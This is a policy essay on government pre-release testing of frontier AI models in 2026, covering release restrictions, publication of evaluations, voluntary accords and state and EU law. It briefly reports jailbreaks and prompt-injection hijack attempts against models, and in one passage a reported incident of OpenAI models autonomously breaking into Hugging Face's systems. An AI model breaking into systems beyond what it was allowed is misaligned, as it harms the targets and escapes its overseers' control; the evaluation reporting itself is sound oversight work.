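OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Its source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

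No law required such approval, but OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and told the government which partners were taking part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company would share names and the government would give feedback, and describes the first users as customers the government had approved.

As with Mythos Preview, the lab's own safety framework did not require the restriction. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version, Sol, stayed below the "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some parts of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also said that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for releasing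 Sol in stages. OpenAI may therefore have wanted some kind of gradual release even without the request.

OpenAI objected to the government's part in the process, writing that this kind of access process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It agreed to the request because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks. The decision was easy because the best model from OpenAI's main rival had been switched off by government order.

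The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. His comments suggest that government testers found real problems, though he was speaking about officials who could delay the next launch. The article doesn't specify the changes or say which agency asked for them.

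The delay probably did OpenAI fairly little harm, because the company had already planned to have human experts attack the safeguards for about two more weeks before the full launch. A delay of unknown length would be harder to manage, and in June no written procedure specified how long a lab might have to wait.

### Who approves the partners

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with AI. CNBC reported, citing a source, that the programme would also let the White House choose who gets early access to frontier models (Quartz, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of a similar programme called Daybreak.

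The White House disputed this. One official said that it gives no "approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web. The denial and the report could both be accurate. A government can approve a list of partners without formally approving the release, and a lab could in principle ignore the list and publish the model. But if a model is going only to partners, whoever chooses them largely controls the release. After what happened to Fable 5, a lab would also be taking a risk if it treated the procedure as optional.

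The evidence is still thin, because CNBC relied on two unnamed people whose account was partly about what the programme would do in future. Anthropic has since made access more systematic. In October it introduced three tiers of access to its most capable models, which security teams can apply for, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. The announcement leaves unclear whether the government has a say over individual applicants.

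One argument for government approval of partners is that intelligence agencies may know that a company has a spy on its staff or foreign hackers in its network, which a lab has no good way to find out. The government also has a better claim than a private firm to decide whether a regional water company should get a powerful defensive tool before a bank does.

The main objection is that nobody has published the criteria. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, said in Fortune that the country has had an "informal" licensing system since Mythos, without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan also report that critics fear officials could favour some companies over others, with no appeal for those that lose out. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law.

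David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, criticized the restrictions, warning that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. On the day of CNBC's report, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks has a fair point about how long a restriction stays useful, though AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 still trailed the best closed models at hacking.

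### Did the institutes cause any of this?

One could read these cases as proof of the institutes' influence. AISI tested at least two of the three sets of models before release, and very probably all three. CAISI tested Fable 5's repaired safeguards just before the government lifted the controls. None of the three releases went the way a lab would normally choose.

Neither institute made any of these decisions, and neither is known to have asked for one. Anthropic itself restricted Mythos Preview. Commerce Secretary Lutnick issued the directive against Fable 5, and two White House offices made the request about GPT-5.6. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so its staff may have advised Lutnick in private. But the evidence that prompted the directive came from Amazon, and by then it was too late for the institutes to test Fable 5 before release.

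Comparing the last two cases makes it even harder to credit the institutes with the government's decisions. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its tests, while Anthropic said that nobody had found one for Fable 5. Yet the government recalled Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak, while GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days. If the institutes' jailbreak results had driven these decisions, GPT-5.6 should have faced the tighter restrictions. The comparison isn't exact, because the two sets of tests differed in access and methods, and Fable 5 may have been better at hacking. But it suggests that officials were reacting to how powerful a model was and to who had warned them about it.

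The end of the Fable 5 dispute is the best evidence of an institute's influence. Lutnick needed some assurance that the repair worked, and CAISI could give it without relying on Anthropic. A favourable result may have shortened the suspension by days or weeks. Without CAISI, the government could have asked the NSA or a private firm, but CAISI already knew Anthropic's safeguards and had people who could start at once.

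The dispute may have strengthened American testing, if Anthropic delivers the access, staff and computing power it promised. But "designated government partners" could equally mean the NSA or CAISI. The four commitments also do not mention any foreign institute, so they did not entitle AISI to access Mythos 5.1 that September.

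## Publishing the results or keeping them secret

The public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's repaired safeguards only through Anthropic's summary. CAISI would have had difficulty publishing its own account because administration officials had reportedly told it three weeks earlier to pause its public reports on models.

After testing a model, an institute can publish a full report, let the lab summarise the findings in a system card, or combine them with other results to describe trends without naming any model. It can also send the findings privately to the lab, or the government can classify them.

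### What an outsider can check

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of a full report. Its 21 pages cover one open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, with error bars, test settings and descriptions of the benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). One public benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat this test, but not PortBench, a programming benchmark that CAISI keeps private.

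CAISI also disclosed choices that affected the scores, so readers can allow for them. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It had the American models' outer filters switched off for the capability tests but left their trained refusals in place, so those models might have scored higher with no safeguards.

A system card gives outsiders less to check. Readers could confirm the two network results in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview only because AISI later published them too. Readers also can't tell what a card leaves out, though labs do sometimes disclose unfavorable findings. OpenAI, for example, reported that AISI couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

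AISI took the third approach in its Frontier AI Trends Report, which compares how long two unnamed systems resisted a jailbreak. The comparison suggests that safeguards are improving, but customers can't use it to choose the safer product, and the company with the weaker system faces no embarrassment.

Private reports give outsiders even less to check. In 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards. Outsiders know the rough number because OpenAI mentioned it, but they can't compare the faults AISI reported with the repairs OpenAI made.

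Executive Order 14409 provides for the last option, a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. Outsiders may not learn which models the government has tested. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). If the director shares too little, a lab may be unable to fix a weakness the government knows about.

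### The case for secrecy

Some findings are too dangerous to publish immediately. A lab can block a jailbreak, but a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could stay useful to attackers for a long time. This is a strong reason to withhold the prompts and the model's answers, but a much weaker reason to withhold the score. CAISI published Mythos Preview's hacking scores, obtained with the outer filters off, and a figure such as 57.2% would probably be of little use to an attacker.

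Labs also have trade secrets to protect, such as the design of their filters. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the executive order requires intellectual property protections and nondisclosure rules when a lab gives the government early access. An institute can usually leave these secrets out of a report without changing its conclusions, but this is harder when the weakness is in the secret design itself.

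Perhaps the best argument for secrecy is that labs share more when they expect the information to stay private. Anthropic gave the institutes a list of known weaknesses in its safeguards, and a company would hesitate to do that if the list might be published. An institute that published such information might also lose access to the company's next model.

The British experience suggests that this risk is manageable. AISI has published results on named American models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both companies kept working with it. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI four weeks after AISI published its account of Mythos 5 attacking real people's software, but no public evidence connects the two events, and the White House's request to hold models back is a better explanation.

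### The case for publication

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes and ask about inconsistencies. In the GLM-5.2 report, the model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench. Six days after that report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 24% on the same benchmark without explaining the difference. The testers may have used different settings. The gap doesn't change the conclusion that GLM-5.2 trails the best American models, but a reader comparing GLM-5.2 with a similar model would want to know the reason for it.

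Independent results can also correct a developer's claims. DeepSeek reported scores for its V4 Pro model that were about level with those of American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek had chosen the benchmarks it reported, whereas CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers couldn't have trained on.

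CAISI's estimate comes from a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI published the formula and the scores, so readers can do this calculation themselves and question the method's assumption that a single number captures a model's ability at everything from hacking to mathematics.

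Buyers and legislators can use published results too. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports testing of AI that federal agencies buy. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quoted the published finding on Kimi K3's safeguards in a letter to the commerce secretary and asked what the department would do about it (Khanna (2026)).

Public criticism doesn't always change a developer's behaviour, though. In July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 had never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building attacks. Z.ai released its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the new model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result fits CAISI's earlier one. The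 four weeks between CAISI's report and the release were probably too short for Z.ai to respond, and a Chinese company may care little about an American agency's opinion. An American lab with government customers would have more reason to care.

### Chinese models in public, American models in private

The American institute's published evaluations show a clear pattern.

| Date | Model | Main published finding |
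|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (with AISI) | Abilities before release, compared with other models; for Claude, also safeguards |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Behind American models in performance, cost and security; risks from censorship |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading American models |
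| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; mixed results on safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Well behind the best American models at hacking |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Most capable open-weight model at hacking |

NIST's news list for the institute includes no report devoted to an American model after the joint tests of 2024. The list may be incomplete, since it leaves out CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. But CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it had clearly kept most of them private.

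There are innocent reasons for the difference. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model after release and test it on its own servers without asking permission or signing an agreement. Because the model is already public, the tests can't reveal the developer's plans for launching it. The administration also instructed CAISI, in its AI Action Plan, to study Chinese models and publish evaluations where appropriate.

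The pattern also suits the government, because reports that Chinese models are weaker and less secure help American companies sell theirs. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, had the headline "Shortcomings and Risks". But the reports seem fairly balanced. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. These attacks use hidden instructions in an email or document to take over an agent. The bigger problem is that an American buyer can read several pages on how GLM-5.2 handles malicious requests, but the institute appears to have published nothing comparable on an unreleased American model since the joint report of November 2024, which covered the safeguards of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

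The DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports named the American models used for comparison and gave their scores. The Kimi K3 assessment gave only an average for the best American models, without naming them. On average, they reached step 28.5 of 32 in The Last Ones, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. They gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. These averages don't show how much the individual models differed. UK AISI and CAISI did not explain why they stopped giving names and individual scores. Some of the results may have come from models that labs had shared in confidence.

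### The pause of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, one week after President Trump signed the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

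CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may have been partly about which agency would be in charge. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

A senator from the president's own party soon opposed the pause. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

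CAISI resumed publishing within six weeks of the Journal's story. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. Assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. Officials may have relaxed the pause for Chinese models, or may never have meant it to cover them. No official appears to have announced an end to the pause.

The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November was therefore too broad in saying that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". The institute has also published guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and its draft on measuring how much AI helps people. For American models, the pause may have made little visible difference to outsiders, because CAISI already published so little about them. But it ruled out CAISI starting to publish more, at a time when models with Mythos-level hacking ability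 were reaching the public.

In his letter of 13 August, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had asked for them. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship, but neither does the 1 May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the June instruction can't fully explain the omission. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and wanted answers by 1 September.

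### The unpublished framework

The government has also kept the rules for its newest tests secret. The White House completed its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). On 30 October, the government refused to release the text in response to Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

Outsiders don't know whether labs will be allowed to describe the government's findings in their system cards, or whether CAISI will be allowed to publish tests that it also contributes to the classified process. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. An unclassified finding could then become part of a classified one, and officials might keep the whole result secret.

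### Why secrecy hides influence

If neither the finding nor the lab's response is public, outsiders can't tell whether a test changed a release. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview before its general release. Government testers may have found a serious weakness that OpenAI spent those days fixing. They may also have found nothing important while OpenAI carried out the two weeks of attacks on its safeguards that it had already planned. Sam Altman's vague remark about "many changes" makes the first explanation somewhat more likely but doesn't confirm it.

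The lack of public evidence is therefore a poor reason to conclude either that an institute has little influence or that it achieves a great deal in private. Secrecy can keep the public from learning that a lab ignored a serious warning, or that it delayed a launch because of one.

An institute could make its influence easier to judge without publishing anything dangerous. A few months after each release, it could state when it received the model, how many serious weaknesses it reported, how many the lab fixed before launch, and whether testers checked the fixes. OpenAI has already published some of this information about CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, and it is of almost no use to an attacker.

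If the institute published the number of faults it found in each lab's model, it would also have to publish how much access each lab gave. A lab that gave testers its filter scores and a list of known weaknesses would probably have more faults reported than a lab that gave them only a customer's access, and could look less safe as a result. Publishing the counts alone would reward labs for giving testers less access.

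## Holding labs to voluntary promises

Outsiders rarely see what an institute told a lab, but they can sometimes find out whether the lab shared its model. Reporters started asking within months of the Bletchley summit, where Rishi Sunak had said that Britain's institute would be ready to assess the next generation of models before their release in 2024, according to UKTN. He gave few details of how this would work, as Perrigo noted in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023).

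### A slow start in 2024

In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let AISI test their models before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed it, according to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful model available to the public, without first giving AISI access. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

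Clark had a point, since AISI was only a few months old and still had to settle with each lab how testers would access a model and for how long. But Anthropic had backed the Bletchley statement four months before it released Claude 3, and presumably knew then that testing would be difficult.

Sunak had described a firm plan for testing, but the companies had accepted only the weaker wording of the Bletchley statement. A lab that gave AISI no access to its models therefore fell short of Sunak's plan but did not clearly break its own promise.

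Politico's account may also have been incomplete. AISI had said in February that pre-deployment testing was under way, and a lab that had shared an unreleased model in confidence couldn't easily tell a reporter about it.

By the end of the year, access was much better. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in August, and the two institutes published joint tests of both companies' models in November and December. They published no such test of a Meta model, although Meta was releasing open-weight models that it could not recall. The bad press may have helped, but AISI was also hiring testers and building its tools during those months, so access might have improved anyway.

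### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next dispute centred on Google DeepMind, the one lab that Politico's story had praised. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google, OpenAI and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to "publicly report" their systems' capabilities and risk assessments, and to explain whether and how outside bodies, such as government institutes, took part in testing. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report with every major model more powerful than the current best. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly met that description, according to Fortune (2025).

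Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, Google published an eight-page model card (its name for a system card) 22 days later, with a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document on specific tests, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

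Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said in early April that the model was an "experimental" release and that the card would follow when the full product launched. But Google had already made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Few people would call a release that wide an experiment, and if the label were enough to justify a delay, a lab could delay reporting on any model by calling its release experimental.

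On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments and asked for a fixed timetable for future safety reports. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) also covered the letter. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that AISI had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

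Google's answer was partly right, because the Seoul text did not require any company to give AISI a model before release and set no deadline for reports. The clearest breach of the Seoul commitments was that Google left AISI out of its April document. Google could have kept its promise by writing then that AISI had received the model late, but it confirmed the institute's role only in August, five months after the release. The late access also seems inconsistent with the Bletchley statement, which called for tests before deployment as well as after, and the late report seems inconsistent with the White House pledge.

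Other companies did as badly or worse. At the time of the letter, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

### What keeps a lab to its word

Google's later behaviour is some evidence that public criticism works. AISI had early access to Google's next major model, Gemini 3, and Google DeepMind promised AISI "priority technical access" in its memorandum with the British government. But the company may have planned both before the letter. Critics also need to be able to find out that a company has broken a promise, and a reporter had to ask repeatedly to learn when AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. Criticism is also unlikely to have much effect on a company that doesn't mind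 a reputation for carelessness.

The American government could also use its position as a large customer to hold labs to their promises. In May 2026 the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the same month. A company seeking military work has a reason to cooperate with government testers, but no public evidence shows that the military agreements depended on testing.

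Government contracts are a doubtful way to enforce safety promises, since officials can use them to ask for the opposite and a determined lab can refuse. In the best-known case of the government using its buying power against a lab, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic for fewer restrictions, and Anthropic did not give in.

Access to classified expertise gives labs a more direct reason to take part. Microsoft cited this expertise when it signed agreements with both institutes, and a lab can't easily buy the same knowledge elsewhere. This incentive probably works best on labs that already worry about weapons and hacking, because a lab that doesn't want to know whether its model could help build a weapon gives up nothing it values by staying away.

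Labs seem to make new promises when they fear legislation. In September 2026 senators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, and that month six companies signed a new accord at the White House. The accord had other causes too, including a summer of hacking incidents. It is less clear whether fear of legislation makes labs keep old promises. Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" labs to share their safety tests, but reports in February 2025 said that Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the next month. By then it had less reason to fear a British law, though the timing may be a coincidence.

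Legal powers created for other purposes have had the fastest effect. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of an export-control directive and later made four commitments to the government. Such powers can force a lab to act, but no one has used them to punish a lab for withholding a model from testers.

Courts may add some pressure on labs to keep their promises. OpenAI faces a class action over a July incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by pointing out that the models acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A lab that expects lawsuits would like to be able to tell a judge that independent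 testers examined its model. But a bad test result could help the plaintiffs, so a cautious lawyer might prefer fewer tests.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft, which has testing agreements with both institutes, was not among the signatories. The companies promised four layers of control, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

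- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevent it from breaking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them

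Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. When asked about people who misuse the models, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that mislead consumers and might be the natural agency to pursue a company that broke a public promise.

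The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to take them, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The newest part is probably the combination of an outside auditor with a board committee. Directors who have read a bad audit can't later claim ignorance. The signatories accepted that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start".

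On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A committee that meets on time may therefore have only a few days of evidence, or none, about whether the controls work.

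These dates make the accord easier to check than the Bletchley or Seoul promises, since by January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each lab will also choose and pay its own auditor, and an auditor that depends on one lab's fees has a reason to be lenient. That risk was part of the original case for government testing.

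The accord does not replace government testing, and as published it gives neither institute a role. The auditors will assess whether a lab's controls work as intended, which is different from measuring how much a model could help someone build a weapon. A lab could pass its audit without giving a government tester a model.

More rules may follow. The White House task force that oversees the accord adopted its charter in mid-October and began 120 days of work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", among other subjects. If the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter, they will end in mid-February 2027.

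### State and European law

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the three states' laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits. By these accounts, none of the laws requires a lab to give a government tester its model before release.

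| Law | Main duties on large developers | Government test before release? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
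| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Test models that pose systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents | Not routinely, but the EU's AI Office can demand access |

California's law turns part of the Seoul promise into a legal duty. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that states the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. Under such a rule, Google could not have waited until August to explain who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a developer can satisfy the rule by reporting that no outsider took part.

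The fines are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. A company that expected to earn more than the fine from an early launch might pay it, though the publicity would probably hurt the company more.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act (2024) makes developers of the most capable models evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, but lets the developers run the tests themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the act, is stricter. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer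 can't find suitable evaluators. The evaluators can be private firms. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

A company that declines to sign the European code is still bound by the act behind it. It has to show some other way that it meets its duties, and the act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Even so, European officials don't normally test a model before its release.

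### Congress and the state laws

A June 2026 House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override the state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state laws, but it would go further by requiring developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes and by letting the government block a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge that decision in federal court. These details come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarised a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. Nobody had published the draft, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

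The talks had stalled by 29 September, the day the companies signed the voluntary accord. Two of the three senators leading the talks, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said there would be no committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On the same day, Cruz blocked the Democrat Mark Warner's attempt to pass a separate AI safety bill without a vote (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

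### Britain's open question

Labour promised compulsory testing while in opposition but, more than two years after winning power, has not introduced it. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was getting early access to the recent main models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). His description of AISI's access was accurate at the time, but on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, and Narayan had no power to require early access.

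By October ministers were speaking more sharply. Butcher reported that Narayan was due to use his speech against self-regulation to announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Those changes would require operators of critical infrastructure to report security breaches that involve AI, but would not require labs to submit models for testing.

Members of Parliament have pressed for more. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including a lack of safety evidence before release, no legal powers to get access to models and no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee argued that people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, which is a shrewd argument to put to a government that wants AI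 to bring economic growth.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has been highly effective but that its reliance on labs' goodwill threatens the way it works. They want it to prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier labs. That would be sensible whatever Parliament decides, because a British law can't give AISI access to a model that the US government won't let a lab share.

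### For and against a legal duty

The best argument for a legal duty is that voluntary testing misses the labs that most need it, because a careless lab can release a model without inviting testers in and explain later, or never. Voluntary testing also puts careful labs at a disadvantage. If a lab holds a model for four weeks of tests while a rival launches at once, the rival may take its customers. A duty on every lab would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among the companies the law can reach.

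In September 2026 a coalition of American groups wrote to the Senate that audits of AI models must be "both mandatory and conducted independently". The coalition did not insist that a government institute conduct them. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), whose signatories range from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Another signatory, FAR.AI, tests models itself and might get more work if audits became mandatory. Klobuchar wants to require developers to work with government experts. Miller of PauseAI UK says that voluntary commitments "are just not working".

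A law would also settle what counts as a breach. Google and its critics could both claim to be right about Gemini 2.5 Pro because the promises had no dates and didn't define a release. Legislators would have to set dates and define a release. They would also have to decide whether a lab must submit only the model or the whole agent, with its tools and internet access, as eWeek notes. The whole agent is closer to what customers use, but it changes much more often.

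President Trump, by contrast, promised on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle" the technology. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Their worry about delay is reasonable if there are few testers. An institute that could run two 28-day tests at a time would finish about 26 a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI released three models on 22 September alone. If testing were compulsory, an institute with $10 million a year could delay harmless models for months. The law could limit these delays by covering only models that are clearly more capable than earlier ones, and by letting a lab release its model if the testers miss their deadline.

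A more serious drawback is that labs might be less candid, offering only the legal minimum to a body that could punish them. Business groups favour voluntary terms, and AISI has reason to take this concern seriously. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. But a lab wants its model's flaws found before criminals find them, whether or not the law requires testing. Labs would probably remain largely candid if the institute kept its findings out of any prosecution.

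A government that can block a model can also misuse that power politically, by threatening a company it dislikes or favouring one whose owner supports it. The treatment of Anthropic makes this fear more than theoretical. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) observes that the White House, despite its stated commitment to deregulation, took a regulatory approach to Anthropic. Secrecy adds to the danger. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), even groups that favour oversight objected to a confidential review process.

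The government restricted Anthropic without a testing law, using powers that Congress wrote for exports. Officials therefore already have much of the power that critics of a testing law fear, without published criteria for using it. A law with clear tests and a quick appeal to a court could make misuse harder if it replaced the informal pressure. If officials kept the export controls and private requests as well, the power to block models would be one more they could misuse.

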